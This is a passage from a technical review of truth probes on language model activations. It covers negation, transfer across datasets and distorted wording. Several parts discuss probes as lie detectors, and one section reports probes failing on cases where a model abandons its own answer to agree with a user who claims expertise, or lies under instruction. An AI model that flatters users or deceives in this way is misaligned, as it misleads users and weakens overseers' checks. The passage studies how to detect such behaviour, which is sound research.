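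Signal detection theory separates the two effects with a pair of formulas, which *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* sets out. Let Z convert a percentage back into a position on the bell curve, H be the share of true statements labelled true, and F the share of false statements labelled true. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

measures how well the scores separate the classes, and

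c = (Z(H) + Z(F)) / 2

measures the lean towards answering "true". In the example d′ is 2 before and after the shift, while c goes from 0 to −1.

The remedy is to recalibrate the probe by choosing a new threshold on a few labelled statements and testing it on the rest. Tuning the thresholds of other methods but not those of probes can also bias a comparison against probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of its probes at a fixed threshold of 0.5 but uses the best threshold for most of the rival methods.

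### Causes that lie in the activations or the labels

If neither recalibration nor refitting helps, the activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones. This cause matters most for an irreducible margin, but it is the hardest to establish because a failed probe shows only that one method failed. Pimentel and colleagues use a probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, to calculate the minimum information the activations hold about whether a statement is true. If true and false statements are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that reduces it to 0.4 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.6 bits of information, though they may hold more. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

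Researchers should test non-linear probes as well as linear ones, at several layers and tokens, to make a convincing case that separability is lost. Poulis and colleagues' results on sums show how misleading it can be to test a single layer. If a small neural network does no better than a linear probe, the probe's linear form is less likely to be what limits accuracy. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, for example, the two kinds of probe gave nearly identical results at every layer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, refitted linear and non-linear probes on reworded statements and found that both lost accuracy, as did the model's own answers.

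Errors near a boundary can also come from too little training data. When each activation has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 statements. A probe refitted on a few hundred statements near a boundary will therefore score perfectly on them, so only its score on other statements is informative. If that score is poor, the probe may just have needed more examples.

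The labels may also differ from what the model represents as true, for example if the model wrongly places Tiztoutine in Niger. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a model may also have no information about a town because it never came across the name in training. If a model is mistaken about 10% of a set of statements, even a probe that perfectly detects what the model represents as true will score only 90%. This limits only probes meant to detect truth in the world, because the activations may not contain the information they need.

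Systematic errors in the model can look like a shifted threshold. If the model underestimates the length of every river by 20 kilometres, the probe will reject true statements that rivers between 500 and 520 kilometres long are longer than 500 kilometres. Recalibrating the probe will correct its score but hide the cause. The model's stated answers can help distinguish the two, because a systematic error should make them wrong by the same 20 kilometres. Researchers can ask about each statement in several wordings. If the model consistently agrees with the probe and contradicts the label, the most likely explanation is a mismatch between the label and the model. However, the probe and the answers could share some other bias, and consistent answers will be rare near the boundary.

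Finally, there may be no fact for the probe to detect. If 60 of 100 people say a 178-centimetre man is tall, no method can agree with a randomly chosen member of the group more than 60% of the time. This disagreement is part of the Bayes error, but it comes from the labels and would remain even if the activations contained all the relevant information. Statements about invented cities raise a similar problem, because a two-class probe must still classify them as true or false.

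A score near the middle is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is undecided or that the probe cannot separate the statements. They recommend adding a third class for statements that are neither true nor false. If a three-class probe identifies such statements on new topics, their activations differ from those of true and false statements, and the two-class probe failed because it had no category for them. Another check is to average the score over many paraphrases. If the model represents an answer and only the wording disturbs the score, the average should fall clearly on one side. If the average stays near the middle, the model may not represent an answer.

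Several causes can act at once, so it makes sense to start with the easiest tests. AUROC and recalibration need only the existing scores and some labels, while refitting needs enough labelled statements of the new kind to train on. The table lists the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated truth direction | A fixed probe's AUROC falls, sometimes below 0.5 | Refit on the new kind of statement | The refitted probe does well on held-back statements |
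| Shifted threshold | Accuracy falls, AUROC holds, and errors lean one way | Recalibrate on a few labelled statements | Accuracy recovers with the same weights |
| Lost separability | Refitted probes also do badly | Try non-linear probes, other layers and tokens, and more data | No reading does well |
| Labels that differ from what the model represents | Confident errors that match the model's own answers | Ask the model in several wordings | Its answers steadily contradict the labels |
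| No fact to track | Middling or unstable scores, or people who disagree | Add a third class and average over paraphrases | The third class carries over to new topics, or the average stays near the middle |

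## Negated statements

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but usually makes it no harder to judge. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is as clearly true as "The city of Paris is in France". If a probe classifies the second sentence correctly but not the first, the error isn't due to the first being borderline.

### The early failures

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. Both studies used small neural networks, not linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten networks for each test and kept the most accurate. They then negated some of the statements to get sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

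Probes trained on affirmative statements about six other topics correctly classified 81 to 83% of affirmative scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% on affirmative statements to 43–56% on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

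They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. One candidate they listed was "true and contains no negation", but this doesn't fit their results. A probe that detected this feature would label every negated statement false and score about 50%. The probe scored 37%, which means it labelled false negated statements as true more often than true ones. Its scores therefore still carried some information about truth, with the sign reversed. But reversing every verdict would give only 63% accuracy, far below the accuracy on affirmative facts, so a change of sign can't be the whole explanation.

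Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for training probes without labels. The method uses pairs of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give each pair two probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. A probe can meet both conditions just by detecting the word "not". At one layer, the probes gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, and their accuracy ranged from 50 to 57% across training runs.

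### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by proposing that true and false statements differ along two directions at once. On their account, a statement's activation is approximately

activation = μ + t·G + t·p·P

Here μ is the average activation for the set of statements. The truth label t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction, which works the same way for both polarities. P is the polarity-dependent direction, which changes sign when the statement contains "not".

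For sentences about cities, the product t·p is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence is negated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have t·p = +1, though only the first is true. So P could encode whether the city is in the country, before the model applies the negation.

Suppose μ is zero, G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2). True affirmative statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a difference-of-means probe fitted to them points along (1, 2). If P is instead (0, 0.5), the probe points along (1, 0.5). The table gives the scores in both cases, with the threshold at 0.

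| Statement | Activation if P = (0, 2) | Score | Activation if P = (0, 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |

With the longer P, the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. With the shorter P, it classifies all four correctly, although the negated statements lie closer to the threshold.

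In general, a true negated statement lies at G − P, so a probe along G + P gives it the score

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

where |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two vectors. The probe's verdicts on negated statements are reversed whenever P is longer than G. If the two are equally long, every negated statement scores 0, and with a little noise the probe is guessing. A probe along (1, 0), the general direction, gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones −1 in all these cases.

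*Truth is Universal* reports this pattern in models from several families, including LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. A classifier that estimates both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It also detected 95% of lies in more realistic scenarios, where the model wrote the false statements, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and computed one truth direction from the affirmative sentences and another from the negated ones. Their sum gives the general direction, and their difference gives the polarity-dependent one. On facts not used to fit the directions, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements and 0.079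 for negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The affirmative and negated directions were about 115 degrees apart. If they are equally long, the polarity-dependent direction is about 1.6 times as long as the general one.

### The balance shifts with depth

The reversal also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the negated versions. From layer 4 onward, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it classified both kinds well only in the middle layers.

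They also measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along each direction.

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction P | General direction G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | smaller and falling | larger than P's share |

If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, P is nearly twice as long as G at layer 7, much as in the first example above. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two are about equal, and the formula predicts that a fixed probe would do no better than chance. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional pattern as a stage in the model's processing that does not persist in later layers, rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

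They interpret the early layers as capturing mainly surface features such as polarity, but polarity alone would not produce an AUROC near 0. A direction that only registered whether a sentence contains "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, so its AUROC among them would be about 0.5. A value near 0 requires a feature that differs between true and false negations, such as whether the city and country belong together. On this interpretation, the early layers have already retrieved where Paris is but do not yet represent how "not" changes the sentence's meaning.

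### Which models generalise, and to what

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues compared models of different ability. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* describes a similar trend with size among LLaMA-2 models.

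Bao and colleagues argue that the failures come from the model, not the probe. In the more capable models, the four kinds of probe performed almost identically, and even the simplest one generalised when the model represented truth consistently. This is a reasonable reply to the suggestion that a cleverer probe trained on the same affirmative statements would have succeeded. It doesn't show that the weaker models lacked the information, because a failure could mean either guessing or a perfect reversal of true and false. They also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so even 0.51 would pass.

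Their choice of layer may also have lowered some results. For each model, they used only the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was the 12th layer, counting from zero, which is about the depth at which Poulis and colleagues found G and P equally strong. The same model might have passed for more topics if they had used a layer a few layers later.

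Other logical words reduced accuracy less than negation did. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes generalised, though on three topics they did noticeably better with "and". The probes may have responded mainly to the presence of a falsehood, which makes an "and" pair false but leaves an "or" pair true if the other half is true.

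### Does a reversal mean that the information is intact?

Reversing the scores of Vicidomini's affirmative probe would give an AUROC of 0.921 on negated statements, so the activations must contain most of the information needed to tell true negated statements from false ones. This suggests that the probe ranks these statements backwards because it reads intact information along the wrong direction, and that the reversal is not evidence of an irreducible margin.

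The most direct test is to refit the probe on negated statements. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread* for six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The test used 748 pairs of negated statements about cities and the activation at the end of a prompt asking whether the statement was true. The refitted probes separated true from false negations perfectly or almost perfectly in every model.

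For probes fitted to affirmative statements, Laubrock's figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 on the negated statements in two of the models before the additional training. After fine-tuning, probes fitted in the same way reached about 0.69 and 0.98. They went from mostly wrong to mostly right while separability stayed near its maximum, as one would expect if only the direction had changed.

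A probe refitted to negated statements can succeed by detecting that the city and country don't match, because a negated statement is true exactly when they don't. Its success therefore does not show that the model has applied the negation. A better test is whether a single weighted sum works for both affirmative and negated statements. If the activations encoded only the match between city and country and the presence of "not", as two separate entries, no weighted sum could do this, for the same reason that no straight line separates the four points in the earlier example about matching entries. Yet in *Social Priors* (2026), a general direction fitted to affirmative and negated statements in Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 within each group. Together with Vicidomini's 0.954, this indicates that at suitable layers the models have combined the two pieces of information into something much closer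 to truth.

G may still not be truth itself. In the discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether G might be a combination of other features. The reply was that the experiments could not rule this out, although G had also worked on new topics and new types of statement. If G is such a combination, some other change to the sentences could reverse it too.

The main evidence against the argument is that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes performed poorly even after training on some negated statements. If the information was intact, the extra training should have recovered it, but the training data probably explain why it didn't. The probes tested on negated facts had learned from about 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones, all about companies, so a probe could ignore negation and still classify most of its training statements correctly. The training data also included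 the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label. A probe that recognised the fact but overlooked the "not" would have been wrong each time. Haller and colleagues refitted non-linear probes on negated statements and found that they performed well. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that LLaMA 30b failed to represent negated facts clearly, though this doesn't prove that it succeeded.

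Refitting matters even more when a fixed probe has an AUROC of about 0.5 on negated statements, because the score may be due only to G and P being equally long. For example, if G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 1), true negated statements lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). A probe along (1, 1) gives them all a score of 0, while a refitted probe along (1, −1) gives the true ones 2 and the false ones −2.

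A reversed probe is also least accurate on the clearest cases, as the earlier calculation for a rotated truth direction showed, whereas a margin would not cause errors on those cases.

These results don't rule out a margin, because the negated statements in the experiments were mostly clear cases. In the earlier example, a model encodes a 530-kilometre river as 490 kilometres long. A probe that relies on that estimate will wrongly reject "This river is longer than 500 kilometres" and wrongly accept "This river is not longer than 500 kilometres". Refitting the probe for negation would not help. Researchers could separate the two sources of error near the boundary by refitting a probe for each polarity and comparing which rivers each one gets wrong. If the probes fail on the same rivers, the encoded lengths are probably the cause, and if they fail on different ones, negation is more likely.

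## New datasets and unusual wording

Adding "not" to statements can make a probe label true ones false and false ones true, even though the activations still contain the information needed to label them correctly. Researchers have also taken probes trained on trivia questions and tested them on arithmetic, and have given models sentences with many typos or unusual word order. Probes lost accuracy in both kinds of experiment, but possibly for different reasons. A fixed probe may fail on a new dataset because its truth direction does not carry over, whereas a refitted probe may fail because the model no longer separates true from false statements in that data.

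### Fixed probes on new datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On new TruthfulQA questions, a logistic regression probe on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 82% accurate. On eight other datasets, which included quiz questions, news summaries and story endings, its accuracy averaged 54%, where guessing would score 50%. The accuracy of a difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. When prompted directly, the model classified 63% of the same items correctly, so it contained usable information that the probes missed.

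The choice of threshold may explain part of the collapse. Both probes labelled an item true whenever its score was above zero, whatever the dataset. The difference-of-means probe's accuracy was between 49.6% and 53.1% on all eight datasets, as expected if it gave nearly all the items in a dataset the same label. A rotated direction would probably have produced more varied accuracies, including some well below 50%. Liu and colleagues reported accuracy rather than AUROC, so it is hard to know how much accuracy a new threshold would have recovered.

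They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds. Accuracy rose to about 70% for both types of probe, and to 77% for the difference-of-means probe on another model, Mistral-7B. Variety in the training data mattered much more than volume, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

Adding examples from the eight test datasets to the training data raised logistic regression's accuracy from 69% to 79%. More than half of that gain came from two sets of news summaries, in which an AI model had written the false summaries but not the true ones. The probe may have learned to recognise the AI model's style. A refitted probe can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to truth, so it helps to know how accurately the statements can be classified from their wording alone.

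*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts the labels in Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using classifiers that saw only the words of each sentence. On most of the datasets, these classifiers did little better than guessing, so wording can't explain the probes' success there. In one transfer test, however, a word-based classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, presumably because sentences that start with a big number are more likely to be true in the first set and false in the second. The published probe for Llama-2-13B was right on only 7% of the "smaller than" sentences, so it may have relied on the same cue. The probe for the larger Llama-2-70B was right on 55%.

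### Are the directions really unrelated?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argued that such failures reflect how models represent truth. Their probes had a slightly different target, which was whether the model's own answer was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between those and the biology or arithmetic datasets.

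Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The pairs that transferred well, such as the probes for two general-knowledge datasets, which had a cosine above 0.7, were also the best aligned. They describe the rest as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Their main model has 3,584 entries per activation. Two random directions in a space that large would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate that two probes have something in common.

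The cosine also predicts probes' behavior poorly, accounting for only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC they lost. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a more extreme case, in which probes for definitions and for empirical facts had a cosine near zero, yet the definitions probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical statements. Activations in that model have 8,192 entries but vary appreciably along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores, but they do affect the cosine. A version of the cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

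The same study tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on others in Llama-3.3-70B. It used definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, on topics ranging from the number of sides of a triangle to who carried the One Ring to Mordor. Every probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind and transferred well to the other four. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie.

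The probe mentioned earlier, which scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, was trained on this second kind of lying. The labels explain at least part of its low score. False statements in the training data were labeled "honest", so a probe that detected whether statements were true would have learned to classify the false ones as honest.

### What training on everything shows

A single probe trained on all these datasets did well on each, so there is a direction that works for all of them. The other probes failed because they were trained on narrow data and learned a different direction.

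An invented example shows how this can happen. In dataset A, true statements have an average activation of (1, 3, 0) and false ones (−1, −3, 0). In dataset B, the averages are (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, −3). Each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-of-means probe trained on A points along (1, 3, 0). Its AUROC is almost exactly 1 on A but only 0.67 on B, and its cosine with a probe trained on B is 0.1. A probe trained on both datasets points along (1, 1.5, 1.5) and has an AUROC above 0.999 on each. So neither poor transfer nor a cosine near zero rules out a direction that works on both datasets.

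But the example also shows that a joint probe can score well on every training dataset even if the model has no general signal for truth. If we delete the first entry, the only one that tracks truth in both A and B, a joint probe along (0, 1.5, 1.5) still scores about 0.999 on each dataset by adding two unrelated signals together. To find out whether a model has a general signal, researchers need to test the joint probe on a dataset it was not trained on. Suppose that in dataset C truth shows up in the shared first entry and in a fourth entry of its own, with the same averages of 1 and 3. The probe trained on A and B then scores 0.73 on C, but it would score 0.5 without the shared entry.

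Tests of this kind have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues reached 70% on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests a real but modest shared signal. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on several datasets and tested on one left out showed a stronger shared signal in the five models with at least a billion parameters, where they averaged between 0.73 and 0.91. In three versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, they stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. Unlike the GPT-2 models, the larger models had also been trained to follow instructions, so size may not explain the difference.

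Azizian and colleagues obtained the least encouraging result. Probes trained on six of their seven datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset, and a more elaborate classifier, which routed each activation to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better. They conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. That conclusion is too strong, since one linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven probes trained on one dataset each. They and Cho and colleagues disagree mostly about how much the datasets share, which may depend on what the probe is meant to detect. A model's activations may represent whether its own sum is right quite differently from whether a given sentence is true.

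There is some evidence that the general direction is a sum of specific ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, shifting a smaller Llama model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers over incorrect ones slightly more on average, while shifting them along a general direction had the opposite effect. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a combination that is useful for reading the model but that the model itself does not use.

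A joint probe may also track something other than truth. If it does well on the pretend-dishonest statements as labelled, it must rank false statements above true ones there, and true above false elsewhere. Jayabahu points out that testing a probe on more data like its training data cannot reveal whether it confuses truth with the answer an instruction calls for. The test has to include cases where the two differ. In Jayabahu's experiment, a probe trained on truthful and deceptive exchanges together recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000.

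Whether the general direction is one signal or several matters little to the question of an irreducible margin. Either way, the activations contained the information and the fixed probes did not use it. Cho and colleagues show this most clearly. Their TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of questions with supporting passages and true or invented answers, while a probe refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99.

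The failures still matter to anyone using a probe on questions of an unknown kind. On a dataset left out of training, Azizian and colleagues' probes labelled an average of 34% of the model's wrong answers as correct, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. A stricter way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of right answers labelled as correct from 52% to 24%.

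### Retraining probes on distorted sentences

Haller and colleagues argue that testing a trained probe on a new dataset does not show how generally a model can use its knowledge. They therefore altered the sentences and trained new probes on them. They fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The experiments used four datasets: True-False, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. True-False is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of plain sentences on topics such as cities and animals. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and OpenBookQA contains questions that need some reasoning. For the last three datasets, each item combined a question with one of its possible answers.

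The alterations were meant to make the text unlike the models' training data without changing what it said, except for negation, which reverses the truth value:

- between one and five typos at random positions;
- stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters, which at its worst turns the sentence about Paris into "The c,ity o,f Par,is is, in F,rance";
- the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "In France, the city of Paris is";
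- machine translation into French and Spanish;
- negation.

Haller and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the last token's activation for each version of a dataset, then tested them on held-out items from the same version. They also measured P(True) after showing the model six worked examples.

To measure how unfamiliar a text was, they used perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

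perplexity = e^(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N)

A model has a perplexity of 10 on a text if it gives each token a probability of one tenth. Text that resembles the training data should have a low perplexity. Haller and colleagues plotted the AUROC for each version of a dataset against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A steep downward slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar.

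### How much separability was lost

On the original True-False sentences, both probes and P(True) had AUROCs of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three declined as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues give slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). (The tables in their appendix exchange the first two figures, but the difference is well within the standard errors.) The non-linear probe was no more robust than the linear one, and the model's own answers suffered more than either. In the other models the picture varied a good deal:

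| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B, base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
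| OLMo-2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

These are the slopes on True-False from the appendix. A method that starts near chance has little room to fall, so a slope near zero doesn't necessarily mean the method is robust. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes, because its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original sentences. The linear probe on Gemma-3 4B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. It seems more likely that this probe never learned the task than that it is robust to typos, though Haller and colleagues don't discuss it.

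The units of the slopes are also unclear. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised. With a single predictor, an ordinary standardised slope equals the correlation between the two quantities, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Several of theirs fall outside that range, down to −5.30 for the neural network on Llama 3.1 70B with MMLU, so they must have used some other scale, which they do not explain. The numbers would make sense as percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. If that guess is right, the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B would lose about 4 or 5 points when perplexity rose by 10.

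A slope depends on how far perplexity rises as well as on how far AUROC falls. If the same typos lower AUROC by 20 points in two models, but raise perplexity by 50 in one and by only 20 in the other, the slopes are −0.4 and −1.0. Larger models tend to have lower perplexity, so the steep slopes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama do not establish that it is more fragile.

The same problem probably explains a discrepancy in the MMLU results. For the neural network on Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues report a slope of −1.76 when comparing datasets and −0.53 when examining MMLU more closely. The comparison used 11 of the 57 topics, and the closer examination apparently used all of them. The 11 include three history topics with slopes of about −2, which would make the comparison's slope steeper. The choice of topics can explain only part of the gap, though, because the slopes given for individual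 topics average about −1.1 for the 11 and −0.8 for all 57. The slopes for P(True) also differ, at −1.95 and −0.59. Both methods' slopes are 3.3 times as steep in the comparison, which suggests that the two analyses differ mainly in how much perplexity rose rather than in how much separability the model lost.

Haller and colleagues tested whether the losses were confined to questions that the model could not answer anyway. They selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the usual multiple-choice format. AUROC was higher on these questions but declined at a similar rate. The slope for the neural network was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions, and the slope for P(True) was −0.67, compared with −0.59. A guess has a one-in-four chance of being correct, so the selection will have included some questions that the model didn't know. Even so, ignorance of the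 facts cannot explain most of the decline.

### Did the model lose the information or the probe miss it?

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. P(True) also declines in most models, which is consistent with this conclusion. If the activations encode truth less clearly when a sentence contains typos, both the probe and the later layers that produce the answer should do worse.

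The 70-billion-parameter Llama fits this account less well. Its linear probe's slope is more than twice as steep as P(True)'s, and the neural network's is four times as steep. All three slopes use the same perplexity values, so the perplexity scale can't explain the difference. P(True) might have started lower and so had less room to drop. But if the model's answers really degraded less than the probes did, the activations must have contained information that the probes did not extract.

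Haller and colleagues' choice of layers makes this plausible. For all but the smallest model, they tried the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th, eighth-from-last and last layers, and kept whichever worked best on the original wording. In a model with 32 layers, this covers the second half quite well. The larger Llama has 80 layers, so they skipped everything between the 28th and the eighth from last. The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* worked best at layer 33, within that gap, in a closely related model. The best layer for clean text may also be too early for misspelled text, which presumably takes more processing to decipher. Poulis and colleagues' results with early-layer probes showed that a high score on the original sentences is a poor reason to choose a layer.

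The linear probe for the larger Llama may also have had too few training examples to find the truth direction in noisy text, since the model's activations have 8,192 entries and True-False has only about 6,000 sentences. Both objections apply less to the smaller models, but their probes also lost accuracy.

### Is unfamiliarity the cause?

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some alterations are less natural than others. Few users, for example, put a comma after every fifth character. Besides making a sentence unfamiliar, such noise can split "Paris" into pieces that rarely appeared as a name in the model's training data. A typo that turns "Iran" into "Iraq" or alters a digit in a date can also change whether the sentence is true. If it does, the original label is wrong, and any method of reading truth from the model could match it only by accident.

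Haller and colleagues would have preferred ordinary paraphrases but considered them hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Cho and colleagues tested paraphrases, using five versions of each TruthfulQA answer. Probes trained on some questions had an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to others, about the same as on the original wording. Fixed directions did much worse in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). Directions that scored at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones, even when the rewording only replaced some of the words. The models in that study had been trained further on incorrect answers, so the result may not hold for ordinary models. The last two studies suggest that everyday rewording can make a probe trained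 on one phrasing fail without making true and false answers much harder to separate.

Perplexity is only a rough measure of how familiar a text is. The training data of the OLMo models are public, so Haller and colleagues counted how often each six-token sequence in a sentence appeared there. Across the altered versions of True-False, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so each measure accounts for about half the variation in the other. AUROC also declined when they measured familiarity by these counts instead of perplexity. They describe that decline as steeper, but the figures don't support this. The slope for P(True) was 0.36 in size, and they compare it with a slope of 0.64 from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

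Greater familiarity with a subject does not seem to protect accuracy either. MMLU topics with low perplexity were often the most fragile. Questions on American history had an average perplexity of 6 and a slope of −1.80, while questions on electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19 and a slope of −0.20. Some of this difference again reflects starting points, since the AUROC for electrical engineering was only 0.64 before any alteration, which left less room for a decline. The history questions also come with passages of more than 200 words, which may make their slopes hard to compare with the rest.

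Translation is the hardest result to explain by familiarity. For typos, punctuation and Yoda word order, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. French and Spanish translations did not measurably raise perplexity, but they reduced separability more than other alterations that changed perplexity as little. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the scores of the refitted probes, although P(True) declined. Something other than unfamiliar text, at least as measured by perplexity, must explain the effect of translation, possibly errors by the translation system.

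In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller losses with translated claims. They gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. Probes fitted separately to each language had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model judged Arabic claims, its own answers scored 0.523, close to guessing, but a probe reached 0.871.

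They then rotated and shifted the activations for each language to align them with the English ones. This transformation is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information about the claim. It raised the AUROC of the model's Arabic answers from 0.523 to 0.841. The activations already contained most of the information needed to judge these claims, but in an orientation that the model's later layers could not use.

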